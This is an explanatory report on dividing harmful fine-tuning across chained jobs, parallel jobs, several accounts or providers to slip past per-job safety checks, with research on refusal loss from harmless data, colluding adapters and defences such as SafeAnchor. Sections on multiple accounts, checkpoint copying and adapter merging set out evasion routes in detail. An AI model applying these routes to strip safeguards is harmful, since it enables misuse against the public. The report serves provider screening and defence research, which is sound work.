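# Harmful fine-tuning divided across successive jobs and several accounts, and how providers can screen for it

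## What is a fine-tuning job, and what does the provider check?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model a little further, on a small set of examples, so that its answers suit a particular task, such as sorting claims into an insurer's own categories or writing in a publisher's house style. Several AI companies, called providers in this report, sell this as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider uses them to train one of the models it hosts, and the customer then sends prompts to the resulting model, which the provider serves over the internet. A fine-tuning job is one training run that a customer orders, with one uploaded dataset and one starting model.

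The same service can undo some of the model's original safety training, so providers check jobs before they let customers use the results. The checks they have published examine each job separately, but a customer can spread harmful training over successive jobs, each building on the last, or several accounts can each order a part. What a job changes and what the provider examines strongly affect how well these checks work against divided training, and whether the provider would do better to screen a model's whole training history or to pool evidence across accounts.

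### What the training changes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). In supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, each example pairs a prompt x with the answer y that the customer wants. The training software computes how little probability the model gives to that answer,

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

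where yₜ is the answer's t-th token, and then adjusts the weights slightly so that L falls. It repeats this over the whole dataset, usually several times; one full pass is an epoch. The effect reaches beyond the prompts in the file. As Snowflake's *Fine-Tuning Has Changed*, a guide from the data company, explains, the updates make similar patterns likelier whenever the model receives a related input. Without that spillover nobody would pay for fine-tuning, and with it a small file can change a lot.

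Late in training, before release, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and customers who fine-tune the model inherit this tendency. Refusal depends on the same weights as grammar, arithmetic and tone, so a job that changes those weights for some other purpose can disrupt it.

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many services use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA. B and A hold 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the number in W. A set of such additions is called an adapter. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide to tuning on the company's Foundry platform, names LoRA as its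 method, while Snowflake's *Cortex Training* offers customers a choice between LoRA and updating every weight. Adapters are also cheap to serve. In October 2026 Microsoft previewed a way to run several of them without separate computing capacity for each, described in *From fine-tuning to shared serving*. Adapters are convenient for anyone screening jobs as well, because one small file contains everything a job changed in the weights.

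### What the customer decides

To create a job at OpenAI, a customer must name a starting model, a training file and a training method, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. The file needs at least 10 examples, though OpenAI suggests starting with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Besides supervised fine-tuning, both OpenAI and Microsoft offer direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model based on an automatic grader's scores. Microsoft also lets customers set the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples go into each update, up to 256) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights.

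Both providers write the training code, keep the weights and run the servers, and the customer gets a model name to send prompts to. The provider can therefore step in before training, after it, and for as long as anyone uses the fine-tuned model.

A customer may start a fine-tuning job from a model that an earlier job produced. The model a job starts from is its parent, and the provider's original model, from which the first job started, is the root. The two are the same only for the first job. A series of jobs in which each starts from the previous job's result is a chain. A model's lineage is the record of every job, dataset and parent that led to it from the root.

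Jobs also produce checkpoints, which are intermediate saved states of a model's weights from which further training can start. OpenAI and Microsoft both save a checkpoint after each epoch and keep the last three, because a model may improve early in a job and then begin to memorise its examples, and the customer may want the earlier version back. Microsoft's customers can deploy a checkpoint, train from it, or copy it to another subscription, so a model's lineage can span more than one subscription.

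### The ten-example result of 2023

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals with very little data. In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, through OpenAI's public service. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Ten openly harmful examples were enough to make both models answer most of the harmful requests put to them, and the OpenAI job cost less than $0.20. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the researchers' policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises the work.

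The models then helped with tasks that none of the examples covered. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a general restraint on abilities the models already had, rather than teaching them new harmful skills. That seems right, because ten examples are too few to teach a model much about writing malware but enough to give it a consistent signal about whether to answer. Microsoft's guide tells customers that ten examples, also the minimum for a job there, are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably. That is sensible advice for teaching a model a task, but weakening a habit takes far fewer examples.

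Data that moderation tools did not flag could also weaken refusals, so the researchers warned that screening training files would not be enough on its own. They then trained the models on popular, harmless datasets, and refusals weakened again, though less than before. This complicates every kind of screening, because a provider can infer little about a customer's intentions from weakened refusals in a tuned model.

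The ten-example figure is poor evidence about what a single job can achieve at OpenAI or Microsoft today. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models and services, gives 23 October 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its tuned versions. Providers have also added to their defences. Microsoft's data terms have covered safety evaluations of tuned models since September 2024, and OpenAI now describes a behavioural test that follows each completed job. The reason behind the figure, that refusal uses the same weights as everything else the model does, still applies.

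### Before training: the data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes the company's first check. Before training starts, Microsoft automatically screens the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it detects harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and is not charged. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have negotiated looser content filters for other purposes.

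OpenAI's guide covers this stage in much less detail, and the best evidence comes from customers whose files were rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer copied out the rejection message, which gave two possible grounds: the file contained "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it was an attempt to produce outputs that violate them. The customer objected that OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of the data, even at a very low threshold, and that the same file had worked for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. If that account is accurate, the file check does something that the public moderation model does not, and its strictness varies with the starting model. But only the customer's word supports the account, and people whose files are rejected have a motive to say the data is clean.

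A provider can hardly avoid tolerating some flagged examples, because classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless examples, it will raise about five false alarms in a harmless file of 5,000. If the errors are independent, fewer than 1% of such files will have none. A rule that rejected a file for a single flagged example would turn away nearly every customer with a large file. But the tolerance can also let some bad examples pass, and the provider applies it to each file separately.

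In another forum thread, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI explained that after moderation the company could skip individual examples and train on the rest, or block the whole file over an outright violation. It would give reasons for skipping examples but would not identify which ones. A tuned model may therefore have been trained on less than the customer uploaded, so a provider that wanted an accurate record of the model's lineage would need to store the examples it trained on rather than the original file.

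### After training: the model

The second check tests the fine-tuned model's behaviour rather than the training file. When a job finishes, OpenAI evaluates the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, propaganda, and advice on illicit acts. It blocks the model from deployment if the share of evaluated examples that fail in any category exceeds that category's threshold. OpenAI publishes the categories but not the thresholds, and the customer can see which categories the model failed.

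Microsoft runs a similar test by simulating conversations with the tuned model and measuring how often it produces harmful content. If the rate is higher than what Microsoft considers acceptable, the customer cannot deploy the model and again pays nothing. The test uses the same four categories as the data check. OpenAI's list is broader, since Microsoft's has no category for help with illicit acts, which is a large part of the worry about weakened refusals. When a customer pauses a job halfway, Microsoft makes the paused version available only after completing its safety evaluations, so in that case, at least, it tests an intermediate version of the model as well as the final one.

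Testing the trained model's behaviour covers part of what file screening misses, because it can catch a model that answers requests it should decline even when the training examples look innocent. In the forum post *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a customer describes training GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without incident, then running preference optimisation on the same answers plus 1,000 rejected ones. The files passed screening, but the finished model was blocked.

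The test can give inconsistent results, though. Another customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, which suggests that the fault was on OpenAI's side. This small incident matters for any scheme that reviews a model's history, because a pass from March and a pass from June may come from different versions of the test, and reviewers can't see that difference if the record holds only the verdicts.

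### In use: monitoring and penalties

After a model passes the provider's checks and is deployed, the provider can continue to monitor it. Microsoft describes two layers of monitoring in its data terms for Foundry. Filters examine each prompt and response in real time and can block harmful content. A separate abuse-monitoring system looks for recurring content or behaviour. If it finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. Automated tools, including language models, review the sample by default, and human reviewers do so where necessary. Customers can apply to opt out of human review and the associated data storage, but automated review may still continue.

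Finally, Microsoft may limit a customer's access, for example by throttling or suspension, if their use suggests severe or repeated abuse. The limits apply to the account or subscription in which Microsoft detected the abuse. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes no penalty beyond blocking the model.

Of the four measures, abuse monitoring is the only one that Microsoft describes as looking for patterns over time, but it looks for them in how people use models, not in how they trained them. The store that holds prompts and responses for human review keeps each customer resource's data logically separate. This is a reasonable privacy measure, but it means the documented system has no obvious place where activity from two unrelated customers is combined.

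### One job at a time

The checks on training itself each cover a single job. Microsoft evaluates the data as part of the import job and the model as part of the fine-tuning job. OpenAI begins its assessment when a job completes. Neither company describes comparing a new file with the customer's earlier files, a tuned model with its parent, or one customer's jobs with another's. Per-job screening consists of checks like these, which examine one job's data and resulting model without using information from other jobs.

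The companies' documents do not show whether either one also pools jobs internally. A provider that had found a good way to link jobs would have sound reasons not to disclose it. According to Microsoft's terms, the service logs only whether a safety evaluation found the model deployable. If so, a later check would have no earlier scores to compare with, though Microsoft could still retest an old model while it exists.

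When a job starts from an already tuned model, the data check covers only the new file, but the behavioural test measures a model whose weights carry the effects of every job since the root. OpenAI's thresholds, as described, are fixed levels rather than limits on the change since the parent model. A chain of jobs that gradually weakened refusals could therefore in principle trip the behavioural test at some point, even if no single file looked suspicious. Whether it would do so in time depends on where the thresholds are set and what the test covers.

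### Who still offers it

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its list of deprecations, though other parts of the market that these documents describe are growing. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never run fine-tuning from creating jobs. On 2 July it extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in the notice.

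This changes the problem at OpenAI but does not fully remove it. New organisations can no longer start fine-tuning jobs, so anyone who wanted to spread training over several accounts would need accounts that were already active. Remaining customers can still train on top of earlier jobs until January, and the resulting models may stay in service well after that.

Microsoft has kept more of the service, mainly for existing customers. It announced that it would keep tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after others had stopped, for anyone who became a Microsoft fine-tuning customer by 31 March 2026. In a retirement schedule from the spring of 2026, Microsoft promised existing customers that they could train GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and deploy the results until 14 October 2027. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, which the schedule put in the first half of October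 2026 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and on 16 October for o4-mini. If the company kept to those dates, newcomers can no longer tune any of the OpenAI models that Foundry had in general release for tuning that spring. That would leave them GPT-5, which was in private preview, and a few open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. On 30 October 2026, Microsoft's *AI on Azure* still included fine-tuning in Foundry among the services it compared.

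It is less clear whether Google and Amazon currently offer customer fine-tuning. In January 2024, Stanford HAI listed both, along with Anthropic and Meta, among the companies that offered it or had announced plans to, but OpenAI's retreat from fine-tuning suggests that the list may be out of date.

The growth is among companies that host open-weight models. In July 2026, the cloud provider Crusoe launched a service in which customers pick an open-weight model, upload a dataset and submit the job, much as they would have done at OpenAI. But Crusoe's customers can download the tuned weights and run them anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Snowflake's service, which is in public preview with models such as Qwen, GLM and Gemma, accepts customers' own training scripts and lets them call individual training steps over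 the internet, so their training may not fit the pattern of one job with one dataset.

These hosts can screen data and test models as other providers do, but they have less control. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the host cannot monitor their use or take them back by suspending the account. A customer the host rejects can also get the same starting model elsewhere and train it on rented hardware. Screening is most effective where only the provider holds the weights. At OpenAI and Microsoft, fine-tuning of such models is now limited to a group of existing customers that is closed or closing.

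## How can harmful training be divided, and has anyone done it?

Splitting up harmful training makes sense only if the provider would stop it in one piece. With openly harmful data that is a fair expectation. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences, data screening, intervention during training and evaluation afterwards can together detect such data. A customer who expects checks like these could divide the work in four ways:

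- a chain of jobs on one model
- parallel jobs in one account, all starting from the same model
- jobs under several accounts at one provider
- jobs at several providers

In a chain, where each job continues training the previous job's model, the changes to the weights build up, so the last model carries the effects of all the training. Otherwise each job normally produces a separate model, but the customer makes more attempts and learns more about the checks.

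### A chain of jobs on one model

Write W₀ for the root's weights and Δ₁ for the change that the first job makes to them. The first job produces a model with weights W₀ + Δ₁. The second job starts there and adds its own change, and after n jobs the weights are

Wₙ = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

The training software computes Δ₂ from the model the first job produced, and the second job may reinforce the first one's effect or partly undo it. Together AI's *Continued Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2025), a guide from a company that hosts open-weight models, warns customers about the second possibility, known as catastrophic forgetting. If successive datasets teach similar tasks, the model keeps or improves its earlier skills, but if they teach different ones, its performance on the earlier tasks can fall sharply. Someone who spreads harmful training over a chain of jobs therefore can't count on their effects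 accumulating. But later jobs can erode the developer's safety training in the same way, because it is also an earlier stage.

Providers sell chained training as an ordinary feature. Together AI introduced it in April 2025. Customers add one parameter to the job request to name the earlier job, its output model or a particular checkpoint. The company suggests using it to improve a tuned model without paying to start over, extend an English model to other languages, keep up with users whose questions change, add knowledge in stages, or follow supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation once users have given feedback. It also points out that most people who have fine-tuned a model have already done something similar, because they usually start from a version that its developer had tuned to follow instructions.

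Google calls its version continuous tuning. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* recommends it when a tuned model has not learned enough from its first dataset, when its knowledge needs updating, or when the customer wants to customise it further. The guide also shows that Google still lets customers tune closed models, which older lists of providers left in doubt. Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, Google apparently still allows this for a fairly recent model, since the guide's sample request names Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the research group Epoch AI says was released in May 2026.

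A continuous tuning request at Google must name the tuned model it starts from, and it may also name a checkpoint. By default, Google files the result as a new version of the same model in the customer's registry, but if the customer supplies a new display name, Google creates a separate model. Someone who looked only at how the registry groups models could then mistake a later job in a chain for the first, although the job request still names the earlier model. Google Cloud also supports reinforcement fine-tuning on top of either supervised fine-tuning or an earlier round of reinforcement fine-tuning. In a reinforcement job, both the dataset and the reward settings shape the model's behaviour, so a list of datasets would be an incomplete record of a chain that includes one.

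Microsoft offers "continuous fine-tuning", for OpenAI models only, which it says is for refining a model over time on new sets of examples. A checkpoint can also be a parent, so one job can have several successors, and a customer's models may form a tree. Each model still has a single line of parents back to the root, unless someone merges models.

A chain of fine-tuning jobs is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. A company that updates its support assistant every month will have a chain of twelve jobs after a year, and so might someone who is slowly removing the model's refusals. To tell the two apart, a provider has to look at what the jobs contain and what they did to the model.

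### Parallel jobs in one account

Suppose a customer splits a file of 1,000 examples in half and submits two jobs, both starting from the root. The jobs produce models with weights W₀ + Δ₁ and W₀ + Δ₂, and neither model has learned from the other's examples. If the harmful effect depends on the whole file, the customer has gained nothing by splitting it.

Parallel jobs give the customer more attempts. If a check catches a share d of hostile jobs and its verdicts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − dⁿ. A check that catches nine hostile jobs in ten would then have about a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten attempts. The true figure for simple resubmission should be lower, because real verdicts are not independent and the same file will usually get the same one. Verdicts aren't perfectly repeatable, though, as one OpenAI customer's inconsistent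 results suggest.

The customer also learns from each attempt what the checks accept, because Microsoft and OpenAI both report which categories led to a rejection. Honest customers need that information to fix a dataset, so a provider can limit the detail but can't simply withhold it.

Judging by the providers' advice, honest customers probably run parallel jobs at least as often as chains. Microsoft recommends experimenting with learning-rate multipliers between 0.02 and 0.2, which means running the same data several times. A burst of similar jobs is therefore normal, but it is less normal for most of them to fail the safety checks. The provider can spot this by counting failures, because they are all recorded under one customer's name. In the example above, a customer who made ten attempts would typically collect about nine rejections.

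### Jobs under several accounts

With several accounts, each job still produces its own model, and the attacker still gets more attempts and learns more about the checks. But the rejections are now spread across the accounts. If ten accounts each submit one job, nine of them may show a single rejection, as might the account of an honest new customer with a messy dataset.

Extra accounts also protect against a ban. According to a Google Cloud threat report, Google disables the projects and accounts associated with bad actors it finds using its services. Microsoft likewise restricts the offending account or subscription. If the provider doesn't link a customer's other accounts to the offending one, those accounts and their tuned models keep working. A cautious customer could use one account to learn what the checks reject and reserve another, with no record of violations, for the job they most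 want to run.

Splitting training across accounts is therefore useful mainly for evading enforcement. It does not by itself give a model more harmful training than one account could. To do that, an attacker must either pass a model between the accounts or combine the adapters trained in each.

### When accounts can combine their training

Whether a tuned model can move between accounts varies a good deal from one provider to another.

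On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, a custom model is by default available only in the account and region that created it. AWS's *Share a model for another account to use* describes how the owner can share it with another account, which then copies it. Both accounts must first belong to the same organisation in Amazon's account-management system, according to AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models*. This requirement helps with screening because Amazon can already see that the two accounts are connected. The stated purpose of sharing is to let the other account use the model, which is a narrower permission than training it further.

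Microsoft customers can copy checkpoints from one subscription to another, so a chain of fine-tuning jobs can span both. This is routine when one company owns both subscriptions, but if they can belong to different customers, someone reviewing each account separately would see only part of the chain. Microsoft's own systems do the copying, so the company can record where a checkpoint came from in either case.

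Google's continuous tuning guide does not cover sharing a tuned model with another customer or exporting one. It does require customers who manage their own encryption keys to use the same key for a new job as for the earlier one, which would link successive jobs.

Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, has the most open arrangement. The owner of a training run can publish a checkpoint, which other Tinker users can then load from its path, according to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*. Two strangers could therefore each do part of one model's training without any formal link between their accounts. According to Tinker's command reference, customers can also export their weights with one command, which uploads a checkpoint as an adapter to Hugging Face, a public library of models. The upload is private by default.

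Exported adapters allow the second kind of combination. If two jobs started from the same root and produced the adapters B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, anyone who has both adapters and the root can build a model with weights

W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

This merged model resembles the result of a chain, but its adapters come from jobs that ran separately, and their effects can interfere with each other. In a chain, the second job builds on the result of the first. Merging also differs from serving several adapters on shared hardware, as Microsoft has begun to do, because each request there normally goes through one adapter, so the changes aren't combined in one model.

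Customers can merge adapters themselves only if they have the root model's weights, which requires an open-weight model. But then they could also train the model on a rented machine, where no provider would check the data. So customers who can merge adapters across accounts mostly don't need to do so to get round a provider's checks. For closed models, the combinations worth worrying about use the provider's own copying and sharing functions, and the provider can log every use of those.

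### Jobs at several providers

Spreading jobs over several providers gives an attacker the same advantages as using several accounts, and each provider can do even less about it. No single company sees all the attempts, and a ban at one doesn't automatically apply at another. Customers also have innocent reasons to use several providers, such as lower prices or a model that only one company offers.

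Fine-tuning done on a closed model can't be moved to another provider. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so one made for Gemini would be useless with GPT-4o. OpenAI and Microsoft have both fine-tuned GPT-4o for customers, so what a customer learns at one company about how the model responds to a dataset could apply at the other. The customer still couldn't transfer the tuned weights, because neither company releases them.

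A customer can tune an open-weight model, by contrast, at a host such as Crusoe, download the result, and continue at another host if it accepts uploaded weights as a starting point. The second host would have no way to check the model's history, but it could still test the model's behaviour.

### What researchers have demonstrated

The published experiments cover chains and merged adapters, and they leave the other cases largely untouched.

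Xie and colleagues showed in 2025 that two successive fine-tuning jobs on harmless-looking data could remove refusals from open and closed models. Li and colleagues retested this on two small open-weight models, and the share of harmful requests refused fell from 74% to 6% in one and from 100% to 22% in the other. The retest used only 50 harmful requests, but the drops are too large to be noise. It identified refusals by keywords, so any answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as compliance, even if it was useless. The figures may therefore overstate how much practical help the models gave.

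The retest provides little evidence about a provider's full set of checks, because Li and colleagues trained the models themselves and no company tested the result before release. As they argue, a data check would probably have passed the files, because the content was harmless. But a model that declines only 6% of harmful requests should do badly in a behavioural test like OpenAI's or Microsoft's, if the test covers the right subjects. The original study is more worrying on this point because its ten models included closed ones. Outsiders can normally tune those only through the provider's service, so at least some of the training presumably ran under whatever checks were in place.

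*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed on three small open-weight models that adapters which appear harmless individually can make a model comply with harmful requests when merged. Ding made these adapters with direct access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. The effect did not appear when Ding merged either adapter with an unrelated harmless one. Honest customers who merge ordinary adapters are therefore unlikely to cause this failure by accident, although Ding tested only one unrelated adapter.

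Ding is concerned with public adapter libraries, where the person who combines the adapters may be a victim who trusted the descriptions. A library cannot solve the problem by testing every combination, because 10,000 adapters make almost 50 million pairs, without counting groups of three or more. A provider that serves the models itself has a much easier task, since it needs to test only the combinations that customers load.

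Both experiments show that training can be harmful as a whole even when its parts look innocent. Neither involved several accounts, so they didn't test how well a provider could link the people who submitted the parts.

### Has anyone done it?

No public report appears to describe a real campaign that divided harmful fine-tuning over successive jobs or several accounts. No published experiment appears to have spread harmful jobs over several accounts to see whether a provider would notice. Laboratory work supports the chain and the merged adapters. The multi-account case is inferred from how the services operate and from campaigns that people have run through many accounts for other purposes.

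This silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. A provider that screens each job separately could host a divided campaign without recognising it, and one that did recognise it might not disclose it, to avoid teaching others. Companies publish a good deal about misuse, but they tend to cover what people ask models to do. For instance, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. It describes them as attempts to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for malicious activity.

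Still, the most likely explanation is that few people have tried. Dividing a job takes patience and some skill, and there are easier ways to get a model that answers harmful requests.

### Easier routes

The easiest way to get harmful output from a model is to jailbreak it, which means writing prompts that get round its refusals without changing its weights. Criminals who sell AI services to other criminals seem to find this good enough. One such service, Xanthorox, was advertised as running an independent model, but Google Cloud reports that it relied on jailbroken commercial models. If a seller with paying customers doesn't bother to train a model, dividing harmful fine-tuning across jobs and accounts looks like a lot of trouble. However, a jailbreak can stop working when the provider updates its defences, so a tuned model may be more dependable.

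Someone who does want altered weights can download an open-weight model, and the best of these are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

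An attacker would give up even less than three months, because most of the closed models that customers can tune are not the best ones. According to Raschka, no public closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro before the beginning of September 2026, which implies that Kimi outscores GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A person who spent weeks getting a divided dataset past Microsoft's checks to produce a compliant GPT-4.1 would end up with a less capable model than one they could have downloaded.

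Removing the safety training from downloaded weights can be cheap too. Lermen and colleagues did it with LoRA for under $200, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), though that figure is older and today's largest open-weight models cost much more to train and run. A hosted service spares the customer that expense and the technical work, which is the best practical reason for an attacker to prefer it. The index measures general ability, so a closed model could be further ahead at a particular dangerous task than its overall score suggests.

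An attacker who uses a provider's fine-tuning service may not need to divide the harmful training. Davies, Winsor and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, found that harmless-looking data could get harmful behaviour past the detection systems of OpenAI's service. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs more thoroughly than the published checks do and gives each job a risk score. With the threshold set so that the agent wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, it detected 56.2% of hostile ones, so a single hostile job would have had about a 44% chance of passing.

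This last reason not to divide could disappear as defences improve. If audits of single jobs caught nearly everything, people who still wanted to tune a closed model would have more reason to spread the training out. Screening across jobs is therefore less urgent for a provider than screening each job well, but it becomes more valuable once each job is well screened. It would also become more valuable if companies again let the general public tune their newest closed models, because the open-weight alternative would then be weaker.

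Some attackers cannot achieve their aims by downloading an open-weight model. Someone who wants to plant harmful behaviour in a model that a company already relies on, for example by supplying one of its adapters, has to work on that model with the tools the company uses. Providers also have reason to examine chains of fine-tuning jobs even if they never encounter an attacker, because honest customers build such chains for the reasons Google, Microsoft and Together AI advertise, and harmless data can also weaken refusals.

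## Does the loss of safety add up over successive jobs?

Honest customers often run several fine-tuning jobs in a row, and even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. When researchers tested successive jobs on harmless data, models without special protection consistently ended up less safe than they started. However, the results so far suggest that if a provider measured each job's effect separately and added them up, the total would often be badly wrong.

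### Five harmless jobs in a row

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the longest of these chains in *SafeAnchor*. They trained two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then programming. Every job used LoRA and ran for three epochs on 5,000 harmless examples. Llama then went through two more jobs, in finance and science. They repeated each chain with five seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and averaged the results. The table gives Llama's safety score out of 100 with ordinary training and with the protection they propose.

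| Jobs completed | Latest subject | Ordinary LoRA | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| 1 | medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| 2 | law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| 3 | programming | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| 4 | finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| 5 | science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary training, the score fell by 13.1, 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller drops at the end to the fact that a model that already answers most harmful requests has few refusals left to lose.

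The score is an average of three things:

S = (R + T + (100 − B)) / 3.

R is the percentage of 200 harmful requests that the model refused. T is its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and B is its bias on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. Some of a drop of 18 points could therefore be in truthfulness or bias, which matter less for the kind of misuse that divided training is meant to enable. The drop doesn't mean that the model answered 18 more harmful requests in every hundred.

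The subject of the last job does not explain the result. Guo and colleagues ran the first three subjects on Llama in all six possible orders, and with ordinary training every order ended between 40.5 and 44.9.

### How SafeAnchor protects a chain

SafeAnchor changes how each job trains and then tests the resulting model. It begins by looking for the directions in which changes to the weights affect safety most. The software takes 500 prompts with suitable answers, some of them harmful requests with refusals and others ordinary requests with helpful replies. For each pair it computes a gradient h, which is the direction of weight change that would raise the probability of that answer fastest. It then builds the matrix

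F = (1/500) Σₙ hₙhₙᵀ.

The leading eigenvectors of F are the directions in which a small change most affects the model's answers to these prompts. On average, only about eight of these directions accounted for 90% of the variation, even though the adapter for a single weight matrix can hold 131,072 numbers.

During the customer's job, the software keeps updates out of those directions. If g is the gradient from the customer's data and V is a matrix whose columns are the safety directions, the software replaces g with

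g̃ = g − VVᵀg.

Here Vᵀg measures how far g points along each safety direction. Multiplying by V turns those measurements back into a weight change, which the software subtracts. In the parts of the model that matter less for safety, it restores some of that change so that performance on the customer's task suffers less. A separate penalty discourages drift from the parent model's answers on the safety prompts.

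After the job, the software puts 200 harmful requests to the model, and a classifier counts the refusals. Let s₀ be the root's refusal rate and sₜ the rate after job t. The software retrains the model if

sₜ < (1 − τ)s₀, with τ = 0.05,

that is, if the model has lost more than 5% of the root's refusal rate. Because the comparison is with the root rather than the parent, small losses from successive jobs count together. The retraining lasts 200 steps and mixes safety examples with the customer's data. The software then recomputes the safety directions, since the job has moved the weights, and merges them with the old ones before the next job.

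With this protection, Llama scored 85.2 after three jobs, compared with 43.6 without it. After five jobs, the scores were 81.6 and 24.9. Mistral started at 88.7 and scored 82.6 after three jobs with the protection, compared with 39.2 without it. Llama's score on the customer's tasks was 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training, and the procedure took about 30% more computing time.

Most of the benefit came from the projection, which on its own raised Llama's three-job safety score from 43.6 to 82.4. The penalty added 1.3 points, and the test with retraining added another 1.5. The test triggered retraining after only 3 of 15 jobs, because the projection had already prevented most of the damage. A stricter projection, which put none of the subtracted change back, gave a lower safety score of 79.6, so some of the updates it blocked must have been good for safety.

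The combined score after three jobs, 85.2, is only 93.2% of its starting value, although the trigger was supposed to start retraining at 95%. This is probably because the trigger measured only refusals, so truthfulness could fall or bias could rise without setting it off. An appendix to the paper gives the trigger's baseline as 91.4, the starting value of the combined score, which suggests that the trigger used that score instead. But then retraining would have raised every run above 86.8 (95% of 91.4), and the average couldn't have been 85.2. A provider that adopted this method would need to test for everything it wanted to preserve.

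SafeAnchor also slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Llama lost about two points per job, and at that pace, a model updated every month would have a safety score of about 68 after a year. The trigger would presumably fire more often by then, so the actual score might be higher.

### Why a running total would be wrong

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used a measure that is simpler and easier to relate to refusals. They gave each model 240 harmful requests and had a classifier judge what share it answered harmfully. I will call this share harmful compliance.

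The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks, each with 5,000 examples: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They ran the tasks in all six possible orders and tested the models after every job.

All twelve chains ended with higher harmful compliance than the root. Averaged over the six orders, Llama-3's rose from 5.8% to 23.2% after the first job, 29.7% after the second and 33.5% after the third. Mistral's went from 52.1% to 64.3%, 70.8% and 68.7%. Each task came first, second and third equally often, so the averages compare positions in the chain fairly. The first job did the most damage to both models and the third did little, whereas in Guo and colleagues' chain the second and third jobs did more than the first.

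In the same results, the jobs together did less damage to each model than the sum of their separate effects. If the effects simply added up, Llama-3's compliance at the end of a chain would be 57.9%, which is its starting level plus the increase each of the three tasks caused when it came first. The worst chain reached 52.1%, and the average was 33.5%. For Mistral, the same calculation predicts 88.7%, and the worst chain reached 76.2%.

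A provider couldn't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because a job's effect depended heavily on what came before it. One task left Llama-3's compliance at 10.4% when it came first, but chains that ended with the same task finished at 47.7% on average. Across the six orders, Llama-3's final compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Three repeats of one order differed by only a few points, so chance is unlikely to explain much of that range.

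Guo and colleagues found almost no effect of order. The tasks in the later study differed more from one another, in language as well as subject, which may be why order mattered more there. Guo and colleagues also averaged refusals with truthfulness and bias, which may have hidden some differences in their results.

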